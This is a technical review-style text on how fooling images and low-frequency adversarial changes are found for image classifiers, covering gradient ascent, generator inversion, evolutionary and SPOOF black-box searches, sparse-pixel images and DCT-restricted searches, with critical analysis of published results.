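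*Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise. Longer runs tend to reveal some of what a unit detects, but high-frequency patterns still dominate. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar artefacts in images optimised to match directions in a network's activations, and counters them by randomly rotating, scaling and cropping the image between steps.

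These searches usually reach high confidence despite local optima, but different starting points can lead to different images. Nguyen and colleagues started from several random draws of noise and got visibly different images for the same class, even though the noise was barely one brightness step in size. Erhan and colleagues had earlier seen much less variety between starts, but in smaller networks trained without labels.

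A single optimised image can suggest the wrong interpretation of a unit. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image had eyes and downward curves, as though the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several images together, with an extra term rewarding differences between them, produced some without eyes and one with upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. The real photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the extra term can introduce unrelated features because it pushes the images to differ.

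### Training a generator against the classifier

Gradient ascent produces one image per run. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) instead trains a second network, the generator, which takes random numbers and a code for the desired class and outputs an image. Training backpropagates through the classifier and the image to update the generator's weights, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. This continues until the classifier gives the generated images the desired labels. The trained generator then produces each new image in a single pass.

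The obvious objective, −log pₖ, does not reward variety. A generator that produces the same convincing "7" every time it is given the code for 7, whatever its random numbers, can score almost perfectly. This failure is called mode collapse, and Suhail and Sethi (2024) report in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* that training on this objective alone leads to it.

Their earlier method made the class code harder to exploit. For N classes, they drew N random numbers from a normal distribution and applied the softmax, producing a "soft" vector whose largest entry indicated the class. They also fed in an N × N matrix with ones in the row and column of that class and zeros elsewhere. The generator had to learn this code while learning to produce images whose class probabilities matched the soft vector. With ten classes and a standard normal distribution, the vector's largest entry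 is typically about 0.3, so matching it does not give high confidence.

The counterfeit method replaces the soft vector with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the desired class and 0 everywhere else. The loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this vector P and the classifier's output Q, defined as Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). When P is one-hot, only the desired class's term is nonzero, so the divergence equals −log pₖ. The method also includes a separate cross-entropy loss, which has the same value. The two terms therefore act as one log-probability objective with a larger weight, which saturates as pₖ approaches 1.

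Two further terms make the images in a batch more different from one another. One is the average cosine similarity between every pair of images, computed on features from the classifier's last fully connected layers. The other penalises the difference between the identity matrix and the features' Gram matrix, which contains all their pairwise inner products. This penalty is smallest when the features of different images are at right angles. Heavy dropout inside the generator adds more variation.

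These diversity terms can be low even when the generator has collapsed. Take a batch of 100 images, ten per class, in which all ten images of a class are identical and the features of different classes are at right angles. Only 900 of the 9,900 ordered pairs have a cosine of 1, so the average is 0.09, close to the 0 of a perfectly varied batch. A more reliable check is to compare images within each class while changing only the generator's random numbers. The diversity terms also conflict with the goal of high confidence, because confident images of one class normally have final features that point in similar directions.

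Switching to one-hot vectors also removes a source of variety, since there are only ten of them for ten classes. It is unclear to what extent the published experiments used one-hot vectors, because the paper still mentions random soft vectors when it describes its results.

Suhail and Sethi tested the method on simple convolutional classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They show sample images for all ten classes of each dataset. The classifiers label these images with near-perfect confidence, though the images look little like the training pictures. They do not give a success rate or measure distance, so the claim that the counterfeits are far from the training data depends on how they look.

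*Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024) gives more detail on the original soft-vector method. Over 95% of the generated images received the intended label, but this figure measures agreement with the label, not confidence. Each column of the paper's image grid comes from a separately trained generator, so the variety along a row does not show how varied a single generator's images are. In a plot of the classifier's features for generated images at one setting of the loss weights, each class formed only two clusters. A larger weight on the cosine term produced more clusters. Two clusters are better than one repeated image, but they still suggest that a generator covers only a small part of the range of images the classifier would assign to a class.

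The privacy paper by Suhail and Sethi uses the same one-hot vectors and KL loss for the opposite purpose, to reconstruct images that resemble the training data. Its premise is that classifiers are more confident on training images than on random ones. To get images that resemble the training data, it adds other requirements, including smoothness and a stable label under small perturbations. Evidently, images can get high confidence whether or not they resemble the training data, so the other terms of the loss have to determine which kind the optimisation produces.

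### Inversion without a trained generator

In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) treat the task as solving an equation. They choose the output probabilities and look for an image that produces them, without training a generator.

Pattichis and colleagues' forward method starts from a random image and runs the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm for up to 30 iterations. Each iteration treats the network as approximately linear around the current image, solves for a correction that would bring the output closer to the target, and limits the size of that correction. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to a solution, so a final step runs the image through the network and returns an error if the output is wrong. They applied the method to two vision transformers fine-tuned on MNIST, ViT-tiny (95.7% accuracy) and DINOv3-Base (99.8%).

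The backward method works from the output to the input, one layer at a time:

1. Undo the softmax by taking the logarithm of each desired probability and subtracting the average of these logarithms. The true logits may differ from the result by a constant.
2. Undo the layer's activation function, which must give different outputs for different inputs. ReLU is excluded because it turns every negative value into zero.
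3. Undo the weighted sums with a pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none.
4. Add a random vector from the layer's null space, the set of input changes that have no effect on its weighted sums.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer, then run the finished image through the whole network to check it.

Many inputs solve the optimisation because a layer's weights have a null space, the set of input changes that leave its weighted sums unchanged. For a layer with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, this space has at least 774 dimensions.

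This method can become numerically unstable. The pseudoinverse divides by the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer passes on different patterns, so very small ones magnify errors. Pattichis and colleagues set the smallest to zero, which makes the inverse stable but only approximate. Inverting the activation function can also fail. They used SELU, whose output never falls below about −1.76, so lower values have no inverse, and values just above that limit have very large negative inverses. The algorithm returns an error when numbers grow too large, but Pattichis and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Given these approximations and errors, their claim that the method can generate every possible solution seems too strong.

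They tried it on fully connected MNIST networks with one, two and six layers. All the images they show, from both methods, received a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for each other digit. Images from the one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, while those from the deeper networks and the transformers looked like random noise.

Pattichis and colleagues attribute this growing randomness to the complexity of the networks, but some of it probably comes from the methods. The backward method adds new random vectors at every layer, so a six-layer network receives more of them than a one-layer network. In the forward method, when there are ten outputs, each standard Levenberg–Marquardt correction changes an image in at most ten of its 784 dimensions, so much of the starting noise is likely to survive. Neither method has a step to keep pixel values in range,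 so the results are hard to compare with fooling images stored as ordinary files.

Two other inversion methods from 2026 start from a network's response to a particular image, whereas a search for high confidence needs only the name of a class. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) uses a pretrained image generator to produce a natural-looking image that matches the complete logits of a real photograph. In one test on faces, a classifier's yes-or-no answers for 40 attributes agreed 92.3% of the time on average. Many images fit the same logits, and the pretrained generator accounts for much of the result's natural appearance. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) contrasts its approach with searches for any input that has the right features. Its approach also uses the activations that a particular source image produced, which can help explain how the network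 processed that image.

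## Searching when only the output scores can be seen

Gradient ascent requires the network's weights. Often researchers have only a black box, an interface that takes a picture and returns class scores. They can still estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value slightly in turn and recording how the score changes, but a single estimate for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 150,528 extra queries. They can instead make a random change to the picture and keep it if the score goes up, which takes only one query per attempt.

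This rule depends only on which of two scores is higher, so it makes the same decisions with probabilities as with log-probabilities, and it is unaffected by the tiny gradients that stall gradient ascent at low confidence. Rounding can still cause problems. If the interface reports three decimals and the class starts with a probability of one in a million, the reported score will be 0.000 before and after almost every change.

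The search can also get stuck. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes problems in which every route to a better solution passes through worse ones, so a search that accepts only improvements never reaches that solution. Evolutionary algorithms reduce this risk by working on many candidates at once.

### One champion per class

For their black-box experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that was new at the time. In its general form the user divides the possible solutions into cells (robots by height and weight, for example), and the algorithm stores the best solution found so far in each cell. For fooling images, each class is a cell:

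1. Fill the archive with random images.
2. Pick one stored image at random, copy it and alter the copy at random.
3. Run the copy through the network, which returns a score for every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats the current champion of a class, put it in the champion's place.
5. Go back to step 2.

One query returns an image's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so each image can compete in every class, whereas a robot competes only in the cell for its own height and weight. An image evolved for one class can therefore become the ancestor of another class's best image. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and cite evidence that it works better than a separate search for each cell. Nguyen and colleagues found that evolving images for one class at a time gave similar results, but less efficiently. The shared ancestry is visible in the best images for three kinds of lizard, which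 look alike within one run, while another run produced a different pattern for the same three.

### Numbers for pixels, or a formula for the whole picture

What a mutation does depends on the encoding, meaning how the algorithm stores an image. Nguyen and colleagues tried two.

The direct encoding stores one number per grey pixel for MNIST and three (hue, saturation and brightness) per pixel for ImageNet. A 256 × 256 ImageNet image therefore needs 196,608 numbers, which start out random. At first, each number has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Early mutations alter nearly 20,000 numbers, which allows large jumps, and later ones make finer adjustments. But if the schedule ran as described, copies would average less than one altered number after generation 15,000, so most copies in the last quarter of a 20,000-generation run would be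 identical to their parents.

The indirect encoding stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evaluating it at every pixel produces the image. Its units apply simple functions such as a sine or a Gaussian. Feeding the horizontal coordinate into a Gaussian makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and feeding the vertical coordinate into a sine repeats a pattern from top to bottom. Mutations alter the CPPN's weights, functions and connections, so one mutation can change the whole image in a regular way. Each CPPN starts with no hidden units and gains them over time, so the search starts with simple patterns.

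On MNIST the encoding made no difference to the final confidence. By generation 200, both encodings had produced unrecognisable images that LeNet classified with a median confidence of 99.99%, and the direct encoding produced its first such images for every digit in under 50 generations. On ImageNet the encoding seemed to matter a great deal. The directly encoded images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% from AlexNet after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image scoring 99% or more. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median on photographs it classified correctly.

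CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website PicBreeder, people had bred CPPN pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for these often resembled the names their makers gave them. The search's highest-scoring images for ImageNet classes were mostly unrecognisable, but many contained features of the class. The "starfish" has starfish orange and water blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search has to find only the features that distinguish a class, not all those its members usually have.

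Indirect encodings remain useful because they shrink the search space. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) search over 130 numbers that control a pretrained image generator. Their algorithm, CMA-ES, draws 22 candidates per generation from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones, for at most 500 generations, or about 11,000 candidates. The objective rewards images that two networks confidently assign to different classes, and the method needs only the networks' scores.

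### A few pixels on a plain background

The stitching and the orange make CPPN images weak evidence that a network responds to meaningless input. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) therefore looked for images with no pattern at all. Their sparse fooling images are a single flat colour with a few altered pixels.

The search for these pixels used differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colours. The algorithm makes a new list by adding half the difference between two lists to a third, and it replaces an old list if the classifier gives the new one higher confidence. With 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, the search takes about 1.5 million queries per image.

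On CIFAR-10, altering five of the 1,024 pixels in a black image was enough to give VGG16, a convolutional network, an average confidence of 99% for every class. ResNet-50 was harder to fool, with confidence ranging from 0% for "car" and "dog" to 99% for "plane". The background colour had a large effect. On blue, VGG16's confidence in "car" stayed at 0% even with 125 altered pixels. Some backgrounds needed no search, as ResNet-50 classified a solid green square as a plane with 99% confidence.

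A search can fail even when such an image exists. With a green background and "bird" as the target, VGG16's average confidence was 74% with five altered pixels but 31% with 25. The best 25-pixel image cannot be worse than the best 5-pixel one, since the extra pixels can keep the background colour, so the search must have missed better images. Kumano and colleagues did find blue "car" images when they used gradients and dropped the fixed limit on altered pixels.

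They worked out exactly when a linear two-class classifier can be fooled this way, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1, a black background, and weights (first class minus second) that sum to zero or less. An image with k altered values can reach confidence M if and only if the k largest positive weights sum to at least ln(M / (1 − M)). For 99% confidence, that sum is 4.6. With weights of size 0.01, as in the earlier linear example, changing 460 of the 150,528 values is enough. Because each value can go from fully dark to fully bright, this search needs far fewer changes than one that can shift each value only slightly.

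On ImageNet, nearly all the five-pixel images failed against ResNet-50, though these runs had a smaller budget. But a run with 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds found a grey image with ten altered pixels that the network classified as a centipede with 91% confidence.

### SPOOF: one pixel value at a time

Gupta and colleagues got sparse images to work across ImageNet with a simpler search. SPOOF keeps a single image per class and has no population:

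1. Start with a black image.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, and draw a new value for it between 0 and 1.
3. Run the changed image through the network.
4. Keep the change if the confidence in the target class rose, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the image has used 50,000 queries.

Estimating the gradient once by nudging every value would take three times this budget. About 72% of the pixel values are never chosen in 50,000 random picks, so the search succeeds without trying most of the possible changes.

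Gupta and colleagues also reran the two evolutionary searches from 2014 on three networks, first with the original budgets and then with SPOOF's budget. The original budgets come to about 2,000 queries per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for the direct encoding. On AlexNet, the reruns with the original budgets came close to the original medians.

| Network | Search | Queries per class | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Success rate | Pixels changed | Runtime (hours) |
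|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 2,000 | 90.81% | 76.74% | 93.44% | 100% | 2.81 |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 50,000 | 99.15% | 91.43% | 98.72% | 100% | 73.80 |
| AlexNet | Direct | 8,000 | 25.89% | 37.83% | 65.40% | 100% | 0.42 |
| AlexNet | Direct | 50,000 | 99.91% | 93.76% | 99.14% | 100% | 1.92 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 2,000 | 51.62% | 50.44% | 87.00% | 100% | 2.84 |
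| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 50,000 | 81.82% | 72.77% | 97.12% | 100% | 75.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 8,000 | 28.67% | 35.02% | 81.34% | 100% | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 50,000 | 79.51% | 71.52% | 96.44% | 100% | 3.06 |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 2,000 | 79.48% | 69.10% | 93.94% | 100% | 2.83 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 50,000 | 92.41% | 87.23% | 99.68% | 100% | 77.80 |
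| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 8,000 | 95.08% | 93.49% | 100% | 100% | 1.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 50,000 | 99.49% | 99.13% | 100% | 100% | 6.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% | 1.65 |

The success rate is the share of classes for which the search fooled the network, presumably by producing an image for which the target class scored highest. Success cannot have required high confidence, because the direct encoding succeeded for 65.4% of AlexNet's classes at a median confidence of 26%.

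SPOOF is faster than the direct encoding when both use 50,000 queries, so the time saved must come from simpler bookkeeping. The CPPN runtimes are nearly the same for all three networks, which suggests that most of that time goes into drawing the images.

The final SPOOF images differ from the black canvas in between about 630 and 1,800 of their 50,176 pixels. On MNIST, SPOOF had to change 21% of the pixels to reach 99.68% on LeNet. Training the networks to recognise fooling images as an extra class slowed SPOOF but did not stop it.

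### What the larger budgets changed

High-confidence noise images exist for most ImageNet classes on AlexNet, but the original 2014 search stopped before finding them. Its results suggested that unstructured noise rarely fools an ImageNet network and that high confidence requires regular patterns, even though the direct encoding ran for four times as many generations as the CPPN encoding. With 50,000 queries per class, the direct encoding's median confidence on AlexNet rose from 25.89% to 99.91%, slightly above the CPPN result for the same budget. Gradient ascent had already suggested that such images existed, quickly reaching 99.99% on the same network. The larger budget combined a bigger population with more generations, so the rerun doesn't show which helped more.

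ResNet-50 fits this account less well. Its median confidence under the direct encoding was still 79.51% after 50,000 queries. SPOOF reached 98.02% with the same number of queries, but its images are mostly black and don't look like static.

### Why the mean is so much lower than the median

SPOOF's median confidence on AlexNet is 96.85% and its mean is 75.42%. Half the classes score at least 96.85%, so the other half must average about 51% to 54%. The weaker half averages about 60% on ResNet-50 and about 99% on ViT-B/16. The median alone therefore doesn't show that SPOOF worked badly for many classes on the two convolutional networks. With the direct encoding's original budget on AlexNet, the mean is higher than the median because a few very successful classes pull it up.

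Nguyen and colleagues saw the same unevenness in 2014, when their CPPN images did poorly on a band of dog and cat classes. Kumano and colleagues later found that their five-pixel images did poorly on almost the same band. Similar breeds may compete in the softmax because their scores tend to rise together, or the network may have learned dogs and cats better because ImageNet contains so many photographs of them. ResNet-50's results seem to fit competition better, because the target ranked first for 96% of classes, including most of those where confidence stayed low.

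Both explanations led Nguyen and colleagues to hope that datasets with more images or classes might make networks harder to fool. SPOOF's results on ViT-B/16 count against this. The model has the same 1,000 classes, including all the dog breeds, and SPOOF still averaged 99.41% on it.

### Black, white and random canvases

SPOOF worked best when it started from a black canvas. Starting from a white canvas slowed it modestly, and starting from random pixels gave the lowest confidence, with ResNet-50 the most resistant and ViT-B/16 the least.

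The search is slower on random canvases partly because the changes are smaller. In a linear classifier with equal-sized weights of both signs, half the proposals on a black canvas help, and each of these raises the score by 0.5 times the size of the weight on average. On a random canvas half still help, but the average gain is only a third of the weight's size, so progress per query is about a third slower. By the same calculation, black and white canvases should progress equally fast, so the delay on white must have another cause, such as the network's initial bias towards certain labels on a blank white image. Kumano and colleagues found that such biases vary a lot with the colour.

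### Fooling a classifier when the right answer is known

Whether a picture counts as a fooling image depends on what people see in it. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, avoided relying on human judgement by classifying tiny computer programs instead. Each program is nine instructions long, with 26 possible instructions, and runs in Avida, a simulated environment for self-copying code. An earlier search had tested all 5.43 trillion possible programs and found 36,171 that replicate.

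Gupta and Adami trained a small fully connected network to tell replicators from other programs, and it classified 99.97% of a balanced test set correctly. They then ran a SPOOF-like search that changed one instruction at a time. All 1,560 runs reached 100% confidence within 150 queries, and none ended on a real replicator.

Most runs ended three or four changes away from the nearest replicator. This is closer than expected by chance, since at most 0.9% of all nine-instruction programs lie within three changes of one. The final programs also shared typical patterns with real replicators. The search therefore exploited something the network had learned about replicators, but had learned too coarsely. The result may not carry over to large images, where a search has far more room to move away from anything real.

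### Is the transformer easier to fool?

Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 the easiest of their three networks to fool. Under SPOOF, its median confidence passed 95% after 13,700 queries, much sooner than for the other two. The direct encoding had also fooled it for every class within the original budget. With 1,000 target classes and five random seeds per search, these results are solid evidence about these weights and these two kinds of search.

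The ranking depends on the search method, however. CPPN images got higher confidence from AlexNet than from ViT-B/16 at both budgets. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with the evolutionary searches, but SPOOF got a higher median confidence from it than from AlexNet. "Easiest to fool" therefore means easiest to fool with scattered or noisy pixels.

It is also unclear whether the architecture is responsible. The search was repeated with five seeds, but each network had only one set of pretrained weights, so the effect of design can't be separated from that of any difference in training. Such differences are common even in studies that try to match their networks. Reznik and colleagues chose two convolutional networks and two transformers that had all been trained against perturbations of the same size, but their ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation (random alterations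 of the training images) than the other three. Separating these effects would require training several networks of each design with the same recipe from different random starts.

Confidence scores may not be comparable between networks. Kumano and colleagues tested four small architectures on MNIST, including the capsule network CapsNet, whose confidence on sparse fooling images never exceeded 21%. But its confidence on real digits averaged only 20%, so relative to its usual confidence, it was fooled too. A fair comparison would measure each network's confidence on fooling images against its confidence on photographs, but the SPOOF metrics don't include that baseline.

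Their comparison also included two convolutional networks that differed only in max pooling, a step that keeps the largest activation in each small patch and discards its exact position. With max pooling, almost every digit reached 99% confidence or more from black, grey and white backgrounds. Without it, every digit reached 100% from black, but most stayed near 0% from grey and white. Kumano and colleagues attribute this to the lost positions, since a network that responds only to the presence of features can give high confidence to an impossible arrangement of them. That may be right for these small networks, but it cannot be the general explanation, because ViT-B/16 has no max pooling.

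Gupta and Adami kept the data and the search fixed and replaced their network with six other kinds of classifier, including a convolutional network, a transformer and logistic regression. The search fooled all of them, and only random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, resisted slightly. They conclude that every machine learning method shares this weakness, but seven methods tested on one small task are not enough to support that claim. The results do make it unlikely that classifiers can be fooled because of the transformer design.

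## Restricting the search to low frequencies

An unrestricted search tends to fill the picture with fine noise, so the network's confidence may depend on texture that people can barely see. Limiting the search to broad, slowly varying patterns can test this. If the search still reaches 99.99% confidence, that level of confidence does not require fine texture.

The suspicion is reasonable, because fine texture does carry information about the class. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. The classifiers got more than 50% right using only the highest frequencies, even though the photographs looked almost blank to people. Accuracy was still above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the photographs looked like blobs of colour, so a network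 could rely on either fine or coarse patterns.

### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a picture as a sum of cosine waves instead of a grid of pixel values. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, define it for one colour channel X of d × d pixels, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to d − 1. The basic wave is

φ(i, j) = cos(π(i + ½)j / d)

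and the coefficient for each pair of waves, one vertical and one horizontal, is

V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) φ(i₁, j₁) φ(i₂, j₂)

where the sum runs over all pixels, N(0) = √(1/d) and N(j) = √(2/d) for every other j. The inverse transform rebuilds the picture from its coefficients:

X(i₁, i₂) = Σ N(j₁) N(j₂) V(j₁, j₂) φ(i₁, j₁) φ(i₂, j₂)

The sum runs over all pairs (j₁, j₂). The transform and its inverse lose no information, and the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. In practice, as *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) describes, a program applies a one-dimensional transform down the columns and then another along the rows.

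For a row of four pixels, the first coefficient depends only on the average brightness, and the last measures the fastest wave. The smooth row 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 has the coefficients 1.00, −0.45, 0.00 and −0.03, so the first two describe it almost completely. The alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same average brightness, and its coefficients are 1.00, −0.38, 0.00 and −0.92.

A wave with index j completes j/2 cycles across the image. The low-frequency mask keeps the coefficients whose indices are both below n and sets the rest to zero. For a 224 × 224 image and n = 32, this leaves 1,024 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel, or about 2%. The fastest remaining wave along either axis completes 15.5 cycles, so its light and dark stripes are each about seven pixels wide. Diagonal waves can reach about 22 cycles because the mask is square.

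### Searching over coefficients

The search is ordinary gradient ascent with the coefficients as variables. It can start from a mid-grey picture, whose coefficients are all zero except V(0, 0). At each step, the inverse DCT turns the coefficients into a picture for the classifier, and the DCT turns the resulting pixel gradient into a gradient for the coefficients. The search discards the part of this gradient outside the n × n block and uses the rest to update the coefficients inside it.

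This works because the DCT only rotates the coordinate system, so applying it to the pixel gradient gives the gradient with respect to the DCT coefficients. Guo and colleagues derived this for the DCT. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proved it for every unitary transform, including the Fourier transform.

Plain gradient ascent on all the Fourier coefficients takes the same steps as gradient ascent on the pixels. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, for example, maximises the "bee" logit of a small network starting from random Fourier coefficients, but optimising these does not by itself exclude high frequencies. Only a mask excludes them completely. Optimisers such as Adam, or weights that favour low frequencies, only change how quickly each frequency grows.

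### How fine detail gets back in

The masked coefficients may produce pixel values below 0 or above 1, and clipping these values adds high frequencies. For example, clipping a wave of 10 cycles per picture width that swings between −0.5 and 1.5 flattens its peaks and troughs. The result is a mixture of a 10-cycle wave and faster waves with 30, 50, 70 cycles and so on, all beyond the 15.5-cycle limit. The faster waves contain about 5% of the clipped wave's energy (its squared deviation from the average).

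Many attacks replace the gradient with its signs so that every pixel changes by the same amount, and this has a larger effect. It turns a smooth wave into one that jumps between two values, with about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that their sign-based changes therefore include frequencies outside the chosen ones. Their alternative scales the masked gradient to a fixed length, which adds no other frequencies.

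Lowering the contrast is a safer way to make the pixel values valid. Moving every value the same fraction of the way towards mid-grey shrinks the existing waves without creating new ones. This may lower the classifier's confidence, so the search has to measure it again.

The final check should use the saved file. Yin and colleagues measure the high-frequency content of an image corruption by passing it through a high-pass filter and dividing the remaining energy by the total. For a whole synthesised picture, the corresponding figure is the sum of the squared coefficients outside the block divided by the sum of all squared coefficients except V(0, 0), which would otherwise dominate the total. Rounding to 256 brightness levels keeps this fraction above zero. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, rounding contributes roughly 0.003% of the energy. A plot of the spectrum needs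 a logarithmic scale to show such small amounts.

A small share of the energy can still change the classifier's output. In the linear example, a change of 0.008 per pixel raised the margin from −2 to 10. In a picture with a standard deviation of 0.2, that change has 0.16% of the energy. A more telling check is to remove the leftover high frequencies and classify the picture again. If the confidence collapses, it depended on those frequencies.

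### A random set of the same size

The mask removes the high frequencies, but it also reduces the number of search variables to 2% of the original. Separating the effects of these two changes requires running the same search on an equally small random set of coefficients.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, give a baseline for judging a subspace. Projecting the gradient onto a random n-dimensional subspace of an m-dimensional space keeps about √(n/m) of the gradient's length. For 1,024 of 50,176 coefficients, this is one-seventh. If a chosen set of coefficients keeps more than that, it includes directions to which the network is unusually sensitive. Li and colleagues found that a well-chosen subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions can keep half of the gradient's length, compared with a quarter for a random one.

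The useful measurement for comparing the low-frequency search with its control is how much contrast each needs to reach the confidence threshold. In the linear example, changing every pixel value by 0.1 in the favourable direction added about 150 to the margin. If the signs of the weights are random, a pattern with the same overall contrast made from 1/49 of the coefficients adds about 21, whichever coefficients they are. A margin of 9.2 is enough for 99.99% confidence between two classes, so both searches would succeed, and success alone would not distinguish them.

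The random control is also biased towards middle and high frequencies, because only about 21 of its 1,024 coefficients would fall in the low-frequency block. Masks of equal size for the middle and high bands help to show which frequencies account for any difference, and random directions that each mix all frequencies test the effect of the number of dimensions alone. All versions should be free to set V(0, 0), since otherwise only the low-frequency search could change the average colour.

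### Low-frequency changes to photographs

Most of the evidence on low-frequency searches comes from adversarial examples. These experiments limit the frequencies of the change made to a photograph, but the photograph keeps its own fine texture. They therefore show which frequencies can change a network's answer, but not whether an image with only low frequencies can produce high confidence.

Guo and colleagues used gradients to attack a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, changing only the lowest frequencies of each photograph. The table gives the typical size of the change relative to the unrestricted attack, and the size that would be needed in a random subspace of the same dimension if the network were linear near the photograph.

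| Coefficients kept per channel | Free numbers | Success rate | Relative size of change | Linear estimate for a random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

Discarding 98% of the coefficients therefore barely weakened this attack. The linear estimate can't replace an experiment, because an attack can exploit curvature, and the average in the last row presumably covers only the photographs on which the attack succeeded. But the gap between 1.6 and 8 is wide enough to suggest that this network was much more sensitive to low frequencies than to an average direction.

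Guo and colleagues also tested random noise, adding noise of a fixed size to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The label changed most often when they restricted the noise to roughly the lowest 28 × 28 block of frequencies, and least often when they left it unrestricted. Restricting the search to low frequencies also helps attackers who can see only a network's outputs. It reduced the number of queries to about a quarter of the usual number for one such attack and about half for another.

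In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) ran the missing control for the size of the search space. They compared masks that restricted changes to 299 × 299 photographs to low, middle, high or random frequencies. Each mask kept n² frequency coefficients, with n set to 256, 128, 64 or 32. No pixel could change by more than 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack aimed for a particular wrong class. The random mask kept whole rows and columns of the coefficient table (about 29 of each for n = 128) instead of scattered coefficients, and its results were averaged over three draws. The low-frequency mask had the highest success rate in every setting they report, so a smaller search space cannot explain its advantage.

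The low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted attack against NASNet, an ImageNet network with no defence. It did better mainly against networks with adversarial training, particularly those that also filtered or distorted the incoming picture. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences had protected the networks mostly at higher frequencies. Against an ordinary network, low frequencies are unusually effective for their number, but the other frequencies still help.

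### High frequencies or useful frequencies?

Adversarial changes often look like fine noise, and early defences that blurred or compressed images seemed to work. Both observations encouraged the view that adversarial behaviour is a high-frequency phenomenon. Yin and colleagues found some support for this view. Adversarial changes against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly across frequencies, so they had far more high-frequency content than natural images.

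However, changes at frequencies an attack tends not to use can also fool a network. Yin and colleagues also added single waves of fixed size to test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The same CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so removing the highest ones would still leave many that could fool it. On ImageNet, a single wave with a typical size of 0.07 per pixel value could reduce accuracy to below 30%.

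A competing explanation is that networks are sensitive to whichever frequencies helped them separate the classes in training. Krishnamachari and colleagues computed the gradient on 1,000 validation images per dataset and measured how its power was distributed over the frequencies. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, those trained on the house numbers of SVHN to low ones, and those trained on ImageNet to a wide range with a peak in the middle. The spectra of adversarial changes closely matched these profiles. This is partly because the attacks follow the gradient, but it explains why researchers working on different datasets reached opposite conclusions.

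Maiya and colleagues found a similar split when they attacked networks at one frequency at a time. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network was most vulnerable at high frequencies, while the networks for ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with smaller images) were most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies. They also trained networks on images that lacked 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

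Sharma and colleagues explained the CIFAR-10 results differently, suggesting that such small images lack a rich enough spectrum for low frequencies to stand out. Shrinking the block from 32 × 32 to 4 × 4 had cut the attack's success against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 54.6% to 26.5%. But the ImageNet pattern persisted when Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs and retrained, so image size alone does not account for the difference between the datasets.

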